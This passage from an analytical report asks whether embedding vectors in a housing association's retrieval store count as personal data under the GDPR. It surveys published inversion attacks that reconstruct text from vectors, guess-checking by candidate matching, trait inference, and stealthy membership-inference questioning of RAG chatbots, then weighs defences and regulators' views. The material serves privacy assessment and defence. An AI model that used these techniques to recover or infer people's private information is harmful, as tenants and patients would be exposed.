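According to *ALGEN* (2025), Vec2Text needs one to five million texts paired with their vectors, and GEIA needs 100,000. Anyone who can query the encoder can make such pairs, but someone who has only a stolen file of vectors and a few of the original documents can't. Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of pairs needed.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an attack that does not query the real encoder. The attacker uses leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to train a stand-in that imitates the encoder, then develops the attack on the stand-in. ALGEN needs fewer pairs. The attacker uses public data to train a text generator for their own encoder, then fits a linear map, essentially a large table of multipliers, from the victim's vectors to their own. The method reaches its best performance with about 1,000 pairs, and even one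 pair gives a partial result.

ZSinvert, also from 2025, works on any encoder that the attacker can query, without training a separate inversion model for each one. It uses a language model to write a text piece by piece, keeping the pieces that bring the text's vector closest to the target vector. It recovers the gist and key details better than the exact wording.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. An ordinary language model suggests possible next words, and a local encoder embeds the candidates. Zero2Text sends only the most promising ones to the victim's encoder and uses the vectors it returns to improve its map between the two sets of vectors. It then ranks the candidates by how natural they sound and how close they are to the target. The attacker needs no leaked pairs and no training, but has to embed about 2,180 short texts for every vector.

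The queries add up to about 13,900 tokens per vector. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues paid, querying for all 10,000 of the housing association's vectors would cost about $14. The recovered text would be far from a perfect copy, though. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 26 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. ALGEN scored 15 and Vec2Text about 9. Vec2Text was at a disadvantage because it had only 1,000 training pairs instead of millions, so the comparison shows which method works best for an attacker with few examples, not which is best overall.

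*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs access to the encoder only during training. Its models, trained on two million text samples, reached accuracies of 75% to 81% on encoders from Qwen, Jina and Google, though these figures should not be read as exact-match rates. An organisation therefore can't block this attack by cutting off access to its encoder after a leak.

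*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks and concludes that all the attacks it lists need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that needs neither. It relies on the observation that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. If "mould" is close to "damp" and far from "parking" in one set of vectors, the same is probably true in another. vec2vec matches these overall patterns to learn how to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without examples of the same text in both. The attacker can then use tools such as ZSinvert on the translated vectors.

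With the best pair of encoders, text reconstructed from the translated vectors revealed information about 80% of the emails tested from the collapsed energy company Enron. The test covered only 50 emails, and a reconstruction counted as a success if a language model judged that it revealed information about the original. In one example, an email to someone called John about the day's trades was reconstructed as a garbled phrase about future transactions that included the name John.

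vec2vec also needs a lot of vectors. In one test, Jha and colleagues varied the number of vectors from the unknown encoder and checked how often a translated vector landed closest to its correct counterpart among 8,192 candidates. With a million vectors it did so 92% of the time and with 50,000 it still managed 81%, but with 10,000 the rate fell to 1%. The housing association has exactly 10,000. If the analytics firm did not know which encoder the association had used and could not find out, this method would probably fail on a file of that size. A bank or hospital with a million chunks would have no such protection.

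The table sets out what an attacker needs for each method in addition to the vectors under attack.

| Method | Texts with their vectors | Queries to the encoder during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 200,000 in the main test | None |
| GEIA | About 100,000 | None |
| Vec2Text | One to five million | Yes, in every round |
| Stand-in encoder | A leaked set | None |
| ALGEN | About 1,000 | None |
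| ZSinvert | None | Yes |
| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 per vector |
| Diffusion decoder | Two million | None |
| vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of vectors from the same encoder | None |

For most stores, access to the encoder will not be hard to get. Morris and colleagues point out that practitioners rely on the same few large models, and anyone can download the open ones or open an account for the commercial ones. If the association used a widely available encoder, the firm's means probably include querying it. The firm would find it much harder to recover the text if the association had trained its own encoder and kept it private.

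### Long chunks, unfamiliar letters and commercial encoders

Keller's chunks can be up to 384 tokens long, three times the longest texts that Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 15 collections of texts unlike its training data and measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words match the original. Reconstructions of questions from the website Quora, which averaged 16 tokens, scored 95.5, and two thirds were exact. Reconstructions of news articles cut to 128 tokens scored 14.5, though about half their words were still correct.

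Seputis and colleagues often got lower scores than that on unfamiliar text. On a biomedical collection with texts of about 127 tokens, they got a BLEU score of 8.6, while Morris and colleagues had reported 22.8. They suspect that the original team used other versions of the model and smaller samples. Vec2Text is unlikely to recover a full page of Keller's letter, but her short chunks, such as a two-line email or the leftover sentence at the end of a letter, are at greater risk.

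Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of "The mould in my bedroom is back and my son has asthma again." With OpenAI's encoder, it recovered 47.4% of health-related questions and instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing, compared with 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages. With Mistral's, the rates for the same three categories were 31.6%, 18.5% and 9.9%. Training Vec2Text for the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

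The health figure is less alarming than it looks. The texts were requests typed to a chatbot, not patient records, and many had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the vector, so their results don't show how much text was recovered rather than guessed. But they also allowed only five rounds of revision and no wider search. Under those settings, GTR-base yielded at most 15% exact matches, compared with 92% in the 2023 experiments. An attacker who used more rounds and a wider search would probably do better than their figures suggest, including on the commercial encoders.

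Guessing can't explain all recovered text, because encoders also preserve strings with hardly any meaning. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords with ada-002 and, using a model they had not trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each password was the whole text, so the result may not carry over to a tenancy number in the middle of a long letter. But it weighs against assuming that embedding removes codes and reference numbers.

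Most of these experiments used English text. The association may have chosen a multilingual encoder if its tenants write in several languages. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that one group of researchers found multilingual models more susceptible to inversion.

### One correct name

None of these scores measures what the GDPR asks about. Suppose one of the association's chunks contains the invented sentence "Maria Keller has black mould in her bedroom", and two methods produce these reconstructions:

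- "Martina Kessler has black mould in her bedroom"
- "Maria Keller wrote about damp walls upstairs again"

The first shares six of its eight words with the original, for a token F1 of 75, while the second shares only two, for a token F1 of 25. Yet the firm can learn from the second that Keller is in the file and roughly what she complained about, while the first points to a tenant who may not exist.

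The share of texts reproduced exactly can badly understate how many patients an attacker could name. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with fake ones. It reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. All the notes were 32 tokens long and contained at least one name, and the encoder was GTR-base, so the conditions were favourable for recovery.

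A nearly correct name can also be enough to identify someone. In one note, the surname "Arntson" was recovered as "Arpson". Someone with a patient list could easily correct that, and a firm able to obtain a list of the association's tenants could do the same for a tenant's name. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how many names their attack recovered, so their work is less useful for a legal assessment than the older study.

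Overlap scores can also be too high, because common words match by chance. Kim and colleagues ran Zero2Text on medical texts after adding random noise to the texts' vectors. The similarity between the reconstruction's vector and the target fell from 0.69 to 0.15, so little of the meaning was left. About 16% of the words still matched, compared with 35% without the noise. A sizeable part of the score for vectors without noise may therefore come from common English words matching by chance.

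A name or date that looks correct may also be invented. A language model produces fluent sentences whether or not the vector supports them, so the style of the output doesn't show which parts are correct. When Kim and colleagues attacked the vector of a passage about BACnet, a communication standard for buildings, ALGEN returned a grammatical sentence about a storage unit. Zero2Text recovered the name BACnet and the topic, but added that it was the most widely used protocol in the industry, whereas the passage described it only as mainly used there.

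An attacker who can query the encoder can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the target vector. Morris and colleagues argue that if the two match perfectly, the attacker can be sure of having the original text. A near match is much weaker evidence. In the example of the glass artist, the second guess had a similarity of 0.99 but gave the wrong birth date and town.

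This check is legally important because one reliable identification is enough under the EDPB's draft. With long chunks, perfect matches become rare, so the attacker usually has only plausible drafts. With vec2vec, the attacker has no original encoder to check against. The 80% figure for emails is therefore weaker evidence that a particular person is identifiable than the 8% figure for 81-token passages.

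### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add a small amount of random noise to every number in the vector. Search can tolerate some noise because a relevant chunk only has to be closer to the query than other chunks are, while exact reconstruction depends on fine detail. Morris and colleagues tested several noise levels on 32-token texts with GTR-base. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

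| Noise level | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 seems a good tradeoff, since it lowers search quality by 2% and the BLEU score by almost 90%. Ten times as much noise makes search unusable. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections, but warned that the noise level needs careful tuning.

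The attacker in these tests, however, had trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues suggested that training with noise might restore some of the accuracy, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) builds an attack on that idea. It first trains a model to remove the noise, then trains the text generator and the corrector on the denoised vectors. A defence that looked sound in 2023 needs to be retested against this kind of attacker, and an organisation can't add more noise to a file it has already handed over.

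Local differential privacy is a more formal version of the same defence. It sets the amount of noise by a mathematical limit on how much the output may reveal about the input. Kim and colleagues applied two such mechanisms to OpenAI vectors of medical texts. Zero2Text lost almost nothing at the weakest setting, but at the strongest its ROUGE-L score fell from 26 to 14, about what ALGEN achieved with no defence. Their conclusion that the defence fails seems too strong, because 14 is a low score and random noise alone left a score of 10. They also didn't report how the noise affected search, so their experiment can't show whether any setting offers a good compromise between privacy and search quality.

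Other designs also change the input or the encoder. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier mechanism that hides random words before embedding the text and then adds noise to the embedding. Song and Raghunathan trained encoders to be useful for other tasks while making it hard for a simulated attacker to predict the words. This made inversion about 30% less successful, with what they call a minor loss of usefulness. Only organisations that train their own encoder can use this method, which rules out customers of OpenAI or Mistral.

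*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports a more successful defence, an encoder that produces one vector for every four tokens and adds noise. An attack in the style of ZSinvert recovered no meaningful words in up to ten rounds. But this result covers only one attack, and the noise may account for much of it. Splitting a text into many vectors does not in itself protect it, since *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from the separate token vectors of the encoder BERT. Most retrieval stores keep a single vector per chunk, so they would need a different search system to adopt this approach.

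### Rounding and truncation

Many vector databases can save space by storing each number in one byte instead of four, called 8-bit quantisation. This would shrink the association's file from 31 MB to under 8 MB. The rounding also acts like noise and can make the text harder to recover. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, it lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments, with no measurable loss of search quality. On short questions from Quora, the score fell only from 36 to 27.

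That makes quantisation worthwhile, especially as it saves money, but it is weak as a legal argument. Seputis and colleagues used existing attack models trained on full-precision vectors. Rounding is predictable, so an attacker could apply the same rounding to millions of training vectors and train a new model on the results. A quantised vector still has 6,144 bits, more than twelve times the number needed to encode a 32-token sentence.

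Truncating a vector means keeping only some of its numbers, usually the first few hundred. Some newer encoders put the most important information first so that users can do this with a limited loss of search quality. Elaasar and Lopes did not test truncated vectors, but they did compare three encoders that produce vectors of different lengths. The encoder with 1,536 numbers gave the most exact matches and the one with 768 gave the fewest. This is consistent with shorter vectors revealing less, but the encoders also differ in their design and training data, and Elaasar and Lopes say explicitly that their experiment can't isolate the effect of length. Until someone tests truncated vectors and measures search quality alongside, an organisation has no good basis for calling them anonymous.

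### Secret rotations

A rotation turns all vectors around the origin by the same secret amount. It leaves every angle between them unchanged:

cos(R**a**, R**b**) = cos(**a**, **b**), where R is the rotation

In the earlier example with three-number vectors, the question **q** = (1, 2, 2) had a similarity of 0.89 to Keller's chunk **a** = (2, 1, 2). One rotation swaps the first two numbers of each vector and changes the sign of the third, so the question becomes (2, 1, −2) and the chunk becomes (1, 2, −2). Their similarity is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, which is still 0.89. Search quality does not change as long as the association rotates its queries in the same way.

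The rotation would stop someone from running Vec2Text directly, because the public encoder's vectors would no longer match those in the file. But someone with 768 suitable texts and their rotated vectors could recover a rotation of 768-dimensional vectors by solving linear equations. ALGEN already learns a linear map from about 1,000 pairs, and a rotation is a particularly simple linear map.

An attacker without examples could still try vec2vec, because it relies on the pattern of distances between vectors, which a rotation preserves exactly. Jha and colleagues tested it on different encoders rather than rotated copies of one, but a rotated copy should be easier. The risk would again depend on the size of the file, so 10,000 vectors might be safe even if a million would not be.

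To count the chunks about damp, the firm would also need a rotated vector for "damp". If the association rotated the firm's queries, the firm could submit 768 sentences of its own and work out the rotation from the vectors it got back. The association would do better to run the count itself and send the firm the totals.

### Encryption

Ordinary encryption of stored files does not reduce search quality, and it makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key. But a standard vector database must decrypt vectors to compare them, so anyone who can query the running system may get them in usable form. Disk encryption would not have protected the databases that UpGuard found could be queried without a login.

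Homomorphic encryption closes that gap by letting a server calculate similarities on encrypted vectors without decrypting them. Researchers had proposed it for text embeddings by 2022. In principle the ranking stays practically the same, but computation is much slower and takes longer as the number of vectors to compare grows. The delay may be bearable for a store of 10,000. Homomorphic encryption would suit the association's cloud host, which has to search the vectors but never needs to read them. It would help little with the analytics firm, which has to analyse the vectors itself and so needs either the key or the decrypted results.

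## Learning about a person without recovering the text

An attacker rarely needs the exact wording of a letter. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which introduced ZSinvert, treats a leaked vector database as dangerous mainly because someone could learn confidential information from it, which requires much less than recovering whole documents. The analytics firm could try to learn such information by guessing what a letter says and checking the guess, or by training software to recognise a trait of its writer.

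### Checking a guess

Candidate matching means embedding a guessed text and checking whether a stored vector is the same or very close. The firm needs the association's encoder for this, but may be able to identify it. It could take a paragraph that is probably in the store, such as a published notice about bin collection, and embed it with one popular encoder after another until a vector in the file matches. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes a method for outsiders who have no vectors and can only query the system.

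Suppose the association's website offers a standard letter for tenants who want to repay rent arrears in instalments, and one of Keller's nine chunks is such a letter. The firm embeds several guesses and finds which of the 10,000 vectors is closest to each. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Guess | Similarity to the closest vector |
|---|---|
| "I, Maria Keller, owe €900 in rent and ask to repay it in 6 monthly instalments." | 0.97 |
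| "I, Maria Keller, owe €1,240 in rent and ask to repay it in 6 monthly instalments." | 1.00 |
| "I, Martin Kessler, owe €1,240 in rent and ask to repay it in 6 monthly instalments." | 0.95 |
| "Maria Keller is behind with her rent." | 0.78 |
| "Maria Keller is not behind with her rent." | 0.76 |

The second guess matches exactly. Two different texts almost never have the same vector, so the firm is practically certain that the store contains this sentence, and it now knows how much Keller said she owed. The guesses with the wrong amount and the wrong name also score highly, but those scores show only that somebody, possibly another tenant, used the standard letter.

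The last two guesses contradict each other and score almost the same. Real encoders have this weakness too. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, compared cosine similarity with a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. On a set of scientific claims, the similarity scores of supported and contradicted claims overlapped heavily. In one example, a sentence had a similarity of 0.72 to a medical document, but the trained model gave only a 24% probability that the document supported it. A true guess can also score low if it uses different words. Nguyen and colleagues' example is "1g per day" for a document that says "500mg twice daily".

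A perfect match, meaning a score of 1, confirms a fact, while a high but imperfect score usually shows a shared topic. Small rounding differences between computers can leave a correct guess just below 1, so the firm should also check how far that guess scores above the next-best one.

Trying every possibility is cheap when a text has only a few blanks. With 3,000 possible amounts and 12 possible numbers of instalments, the firm would need 36,000 guesses for Keller. At about 25 tokens per guess and the price Morris and colleagues paid in 2023, embedding them would cost about nine cents, or about $180 for 2,000 tenants. If the chunk also contained a date, the firm would need several hundred times as many guesses. An added sentence in Keller's own words would rule out a perfect match.

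Nobody could guess her two-page letter about mould in this way. But a neighbour who wrote to the association about her parking still has the text, and could use the leaked file to check whether the association had kept that letter. The neighbour would split the letter as the association's software does, embed the pieces and look for matches in the file.

### The comparison with hashed email addresses

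Companies often replace email addresses with hashes before sharing customer lists. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can run it backwards. But anyone can hash known addresses and look for the resulting codes in the shared list. The EDPB treats a dataset as plainly not anonymous if it contains pseudonyms that someone can easily reverse engineer to discover an identifier (draft guidelines, paragraph 50).

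Vectors of standard letters have the same weakness, because there are few texts to try. They are easier to attack than hashes in one respect, because a partly right guess produces a vector closer to the stored one. Vec2Text uses this closeness to improve its guesses, and the firm could use it to find the right name first and then the amount. With a hash, changing a single character in an email address produces an unrelated result, so a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one.

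However, email addresses are short and circulate in marketing lists, whereas only the sender and recipient may have a copy of a personal letter. The comparison is therefore a good argument for treating vectors of forms, short messages and published texts as personal data if those texts identify someone, but it applies poorly to a page of Keller's own prose.

### Reading a trait from the numbers

In attribute inference, an attacker predicts a fact about a person from a vector without recovering the text. Song and Raghunathan treated this as an ordinary classification task, in which the attacker trains a classifier on vectors labelled with a trait, such as who wrote the text, and applies it to unlabelled vectors. They assumed the attacker has few labelled vectors, because labelled sensitive data are hard to get.

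Authorship matters more than most traits here, because it could let the firm combine Keller's nine separate vectors into one record.

*Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker without labelled vectors can embed a list of possible attributes and choose the one closest to the target. This method always produces an answer, even if nothing on the list is true. Jha and colleagues combined it with vec2vec, comparing translated vectors of patient records with 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted a success if at least one of the *k* closest descriptions applied to the patient. This measure is generous for legal purposes, since the attacker would not know which of the *k* was right.

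In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), Liu, Qu and colleagues tested how well classifiers could predict patients' recorded race from vectors of hospital notes. They trained the classifiers on 20,000 labelled examples and tested them on 2,500, divided equally among five groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The vectors came from the language model Llama 3.1 rather than a dedicated embedding model. When Liu and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over the whole text, which resembles how many embedding models work, the classifiers were right about 32% of the time. They were right about 23% of the time when given only the last token's vector. Recorded gender was much easier to predict, with 77% accuracy from the last token's vector, compared with 50% for guessing.

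Training the model to hide race in the last token's vector brought accuracy on that vector down to 20.3%, but the averaged vector from the same model still gave about 32%. An organisation that wants to rely on such a defence therefore has to test the exact vectors it shares.

Some of a classifier's accuracy may be achievable without the vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied embeddings of chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The sensitive trait was whether the patient had a chest tube. The tube and the diagnosis often occur together, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without an embedding.

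He and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best AUC that someone can reach from the known fact alone is

AUC = ½ + |β| / 2,

where β is the share of people with the trait for whom the known fact is true, minus the same share among people without the trait. If 60% of tenants in arrears had complained about damp, and 20% of other tenants had, β would be 0.4. The firm could then reach an AUC of 0.7 for arrears just by knowing who had complained.

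A vector attack that scores below this level can still reveal something new. After a standard method was used to remove information about chest tubes from the X-ray embeddings, an attack on them did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. A simple audit would therefore have passed them, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same check would work for letters. The association should compare tenants who are alike in what the firm already knows and test whether the vectors can still be used to distinguish them.

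### Questions to the chatbot

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in a dataset. An attacker targeting a retrieval system typically has the document and can use the chatbot, but cannot see the vectors or the stored text.

*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind, in which the attacker asks the chatbot directly whether a passage appears in its context. *Generating Is Believing* (2024) measured how closely the chatbot's answer resembled the document. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) blanked out words and counted how many the chatbot filled in correctly. Such prompts look odd, and when Naseh, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o screen them in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it flagged all the direct questions,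 93% of the blanked-out texts and 63% of the prompts for the similarity attack.

Their own attack uses ordinary questions:

1. A language model reads the document and writes a short summary and 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it.
2. Another model answers the questions from the document.
3. The attacker puts each question to the chatbot, together with the summary so that the search finds the right document.
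4. The score rises with every correct answer and falls with every "I don't know".

GPT-4o flagged only about 1% of these questions, and the attack cost less than two cents per document.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of questions to five by making them open-ended. They split each answer into claims and used a model to judge whether the document supported at least one. Both teams tested 1,000 documents that were in the store and 1,000 that were not, from each of three scientific and medical collections. The table shows the share of stored documents that each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of the documents not in the store. The ranges cover four language models.

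| Collection | Naseh and colleagues, 30 questions | Nguyen and colleagues, 5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 51–90% | 34–78% |
| SCIDOCS | 67–91% | 31–91% |
| TREC-COVID | 26–52% | 31–71% |

The two columns come from different search set-ups, so they don't show which attack is better. Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks on the same system, and the older one found almost nothing at this error rate. But they allowed it only five questions instead of the 30 it was designed for.

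Naseh and colleagues attributed false alarms to similar documents in the store and to questions the language model could answer without retrieval. A language model probably couldn't answer questions about Keller's mould that way, but several tenants may have written about the same damp wall. The attack also requires documents long and specific enough for 30 questions, which rules out a two-line email. The risk may therefore be lower for short letters, and higher for long, personal ones, than the results for scientific abstracts suggest.

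Defences have had limited success. Adding noise to the chatbot's output lowered the AUC of the five-question attack from 0.99 to about 0.91 on two collections and from 0.89 to 0.84 on the third. Rephrasing the questions or instructing the chatbot not to reveal its sources made less difference. Choi, Park and colleagues proposed flagging questions that are unusually close to a single stored document (*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, 2025). They reported that this stopped attackers while keeping the system useful. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector, it caught 45% to 99% of their attack questions but also flagged 52% to 88% of harmless ones. They attribute the false alarms to users who ask about specific documents, as the association's caseworkers do.

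*DCMI* (2025) suggests turning retrieved documents into short triples, such as (Keller, reported, mould), before the language model reads them. This removes the incidental wording that some attacks rely on. It would probably protect less against questions about the facts themselves, because the triples preserve the facts.

The simplest protection is to limit who can use the chatbot. Caseworkers who are allowed to read the letters gain nothing from membership inference. If the association opened the chatbot to tenants or the public, the attacks would become a concern.

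### What the chatbot shows about the vectors

When Nguyen and colleagues ran their questions with retrieval switched off, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, no better than guessing, so the attack depended on the retrieved passages. But the language model receives those passages as text. The vectors only help to select them, and a keyword search that found the same passages would reveal as much. These experiments are strong evidence that a retrieval system can reveal whose documents it holds, but not that the analytics firm could learn the same from 31 MB of numbers, because the firm has neither the chatbot nor the text behind it.

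The firm can do the equivalent through candidate matching. If it already has a document, it can embed the document's chunks and look for perfect matches, which is simpler and more reliable than asking 30 questions.

A system can also leak information about people when the vectors are unreadable. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers a server that holds encrypted text and encrypted vectors but sees which record numbers each search returns. Searches tend to return related records together, and the attack uses this pattern to infer hidden labels such as diagnoses. Homomorphic encryption might therefore not stop the association's cloud host from learning which tenants have similar problems.

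A separate risk is that embeddings can reveal whether a person's data was used to train the encoder. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) reports that embeddings from some heart-monitoring encoders clearly separated recordings used in training from others, while embeddings from encoders trained differently did so at close to chance level on one dataset. If the association uses a ready-made encoder, this risk falls on the people whose data trained it, not on the tenants. If the association trains the encoder further on its own letters, tenants are at risk too.

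### When an inference counts

An inference counts against the EDPB's No Inference criterion only if it concerns one identifiable person and affects that person's rights and interests. Under paragraph 67 of the draft, it must also rely on the data under assessment and not be available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

Two examples show what the last condition excludes. Someone who reads that green is a popular colour might infer that Connor likes green, but this doesn't make the statement personal data about Connor. A bank may learn from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. If it then rejects a new applicant with those attributes because it predicts they won't repay, the prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records do not relate to them.

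Paragraph 71 offers three ways to tell whether an inference relies on the data. The best is to trace how someone drew it. If that is impossible, one can make a second version of the data without the person's records and see whether the inference still works. If the original dataset no longer exists, showing that general knowledge would have supported the inference creates a rebuttable presumption that it did not rely on the data.

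A footnote in the draft states the second method more formally. D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without anything relating to the person, and A is the process that produces the data under assessment. An inference that works equally well from A(D) and A(D′) comes from the population at large, while one that works only from A(D) relies on that person's records.

### Taking Keller out of the file

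For the association, D is the 10,000 chunks and A is the encoder. Removing Keller's 14 chunks leaves D′, with 9,986 chunks. Because the encoder processes each chunk separately, A(D′) is the old file without those 14 vectors and otherwise unchanged. The perfect match with the instalment letter disappears. That match can also be traced to its source, since it leads to one vector, which comes from one chunk.

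Both methods are harder with a language model trained on the letters. Every letter can influence any of the model's weights, and producing A(D′) would mean retraining the model without Keller's data. So it is easier to show that an inference relies on a person's record when the inference comes from a vector store than when it comes from a trained model.

But a vector is personal data only if someone can infer something about an identifiable person from it. Dependence on the chunk isn't enough, because every vector depends on its chunk, including the vector of the bin collection notice. The comparison only shows where an inference came from.

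Under the footnote, the removal covers all data relating to the person, so the association must remove the neighbours' five chunks about Keller as well as her own nine. If it filtered only by sender, someone might still learn about her parking from a neighbour's letter, and the association could mistake that information for general knowledge.

The argument would be weaker still if the association had trained the encoder on its own letters. Removing Keller from D would then change the encoder, and therefore every vector in the file. The association would face the same retraining problem as with a language model.

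Attribute inference mixes the two sources of knowledge. If Keller's data were removed, a classifier trained on other tenants' vectors would still exist, but it would have no vector of hers to classify. Only the guess that anyone could make about a tenant like her would remain. Unlike the loan applicant, who was never in the bank's records, Keller is in the file, so anything her vector adds to that guess comes from her own letter. The hospital experiment had equal numbers of patients from each racial group by design, and the vectors raised the accuracy of inferring race from 20% to about 32%. That gain relied on the patients' own records, but it may still be too small to count.

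### Right without knowing it

Under paragraph 87, an inference must also be reliable enough to act on. The salary inference in the EDPB's Example 20 is not reliable enough, because whoever draws it cannot tell which employee's figure is correct.

The race classifier looks much like this example. It is right about a third of the time, and the holder cannot tell from that average which answers are right. But most classifiers also produce a probability for each answer, and a classifier with low average accuracy can still be reliable for a few people. Since success against one person is enough, the association should check the most confident predictions separately before relying on Example 20.

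Candidate matching falls outside the example, because the holder learns from a perfect match which guess is correct. The match proves only what Keller wrote. She may have got the amount wrong, but inaccurate information about her is still personal data. The text must also identify her. If the chunk began "I owe €1,240" and her name appeared only in the metadata, the firm would learn that some tenant had written this but need another way to find out who.

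How much membership inference reveals depends partly on what the store is for. Paragraph 79 describes membership as a possible first step towards other inferences, or as revealing in itself. In the EDPB's example, someone works out that Alex's data were in a dataset about members of a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. Finding one of Keller's letters in a general correspondence store shows little more than that she wrote to her landlord, but its presence in a store of eviction cases would reveal a great deal about her.

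The attacker's confidence in a positive result depends on how likely the letter already was to be in the store. Suppose someone tests 1,000 letters, of which ten are in the store. At the error rates in the table, the attack would find between three and nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so at most about half of its positive results would be correct. If the attacker instead has a single letter and thinks there is an even chance that the association holds it, a positive result raises that probability to between 96% and 99%. The same attack could therefore meet the test in paragraph 87 when used by a neighbour with a well-founded suspicion, but not when used by someone searching at random.

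## Deciding the status of a particular index

Regulators have published little on whether stored vectors are personal data, and the clearest statements come from Germany. BayLfD addresses the question in a note for Bavarian public bodies, which refers to guidance from March 2026. It treats embedding as processing of personal data whenever the source documents contain any. It considers that the resulting vectors regularly remain personal data, because someone can use a similarity search to draw conclusions about the source content. Public bodies therefore have to prevent unauthorised access to the vector database and reconstruction from it.

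That reasoning fits an organisation that also holds the documents, where a caseworker can search for "mould" and get Keller's letter. The reasoning is less convincing for someone who has only the vectors. If they can embed the word "mould", they can find the closest vectors and conclude that those passages are probably about mould, but they don't learn who wrote them. To identify the writer, they would also need something like a sender field, a copy of the text or a successful inversion. BayLfD doesn't distinguish between holders, though "regularly" leaves room for exceptions.

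The Datenschutzkonferenz's guidance gives people rights over a vector database only so far as it involves personal data, but assumes elsewhere that it often will. Under the guidance, an organisation needs a legal basis for embedding documents about people and storing the result, and it should check whether embedding them still serves the original purpose. But in the guidance's scenario, one organisation runs the whole system on its own premises and stores the text chunks together with the vectors. The text alone would justify all these duties, so the guidance doesn't settle the status of vectors stored without text. It also leaves open what changes when several operators share the system.

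A search found no French, UK or EU-level statements on the status of stored embeddings. The closest document from the French regulator, CNIL, is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), but it concerns AI models, and CNIL cautions that its criteria don't automatically apply to other anonymisation questions. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by the French advisory council CIANum, describes a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an AI agent and can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still contains the data. The housing association would have the same problem with leftover vectors, but CIANum is concerned with where copies end up rather than what form they take.

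The UK regulator, the ICO, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO sees RAG as a way to improve accuracy and stresses that UK data protection law fully applies to the personal information agents process. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) gives EU institutions practical advice but prescribes no specific technical measures. The *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) of the Council of Europe, which is not part of the EU, class retrieval as a risk of the whole system rather than of the model. They add that erasure may become particularly complex where personal data sit in model parameters, logs or memory systems.

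A public body in Munich can therefore follow its regulator's view, while a company in Lyon or Leeds has to apply the general test itself.

### The argument that vectors are anonymous

BayLfD's position faces a serious counterargument. A vector shows no name, address or date, and nobody can say what any one of its 768 numbers means. Inversion works well on short passages under favourable conditions but poorly on full pages, and its fluent output mixes facts with invented details. Under *EDPS v SRB*, data can be anonymous for a holder who has no realistic way to identify the person. On this view, an isolated vector is more like a statistic about language than a record about a tenant.

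Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) has made a similar argument about language models. Its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, concludes that these models store no personal data. By its reasoning, merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and people can't direct access or erasure requests at the model itself, but they can still direct them at the inputs and outputs of the system around it.

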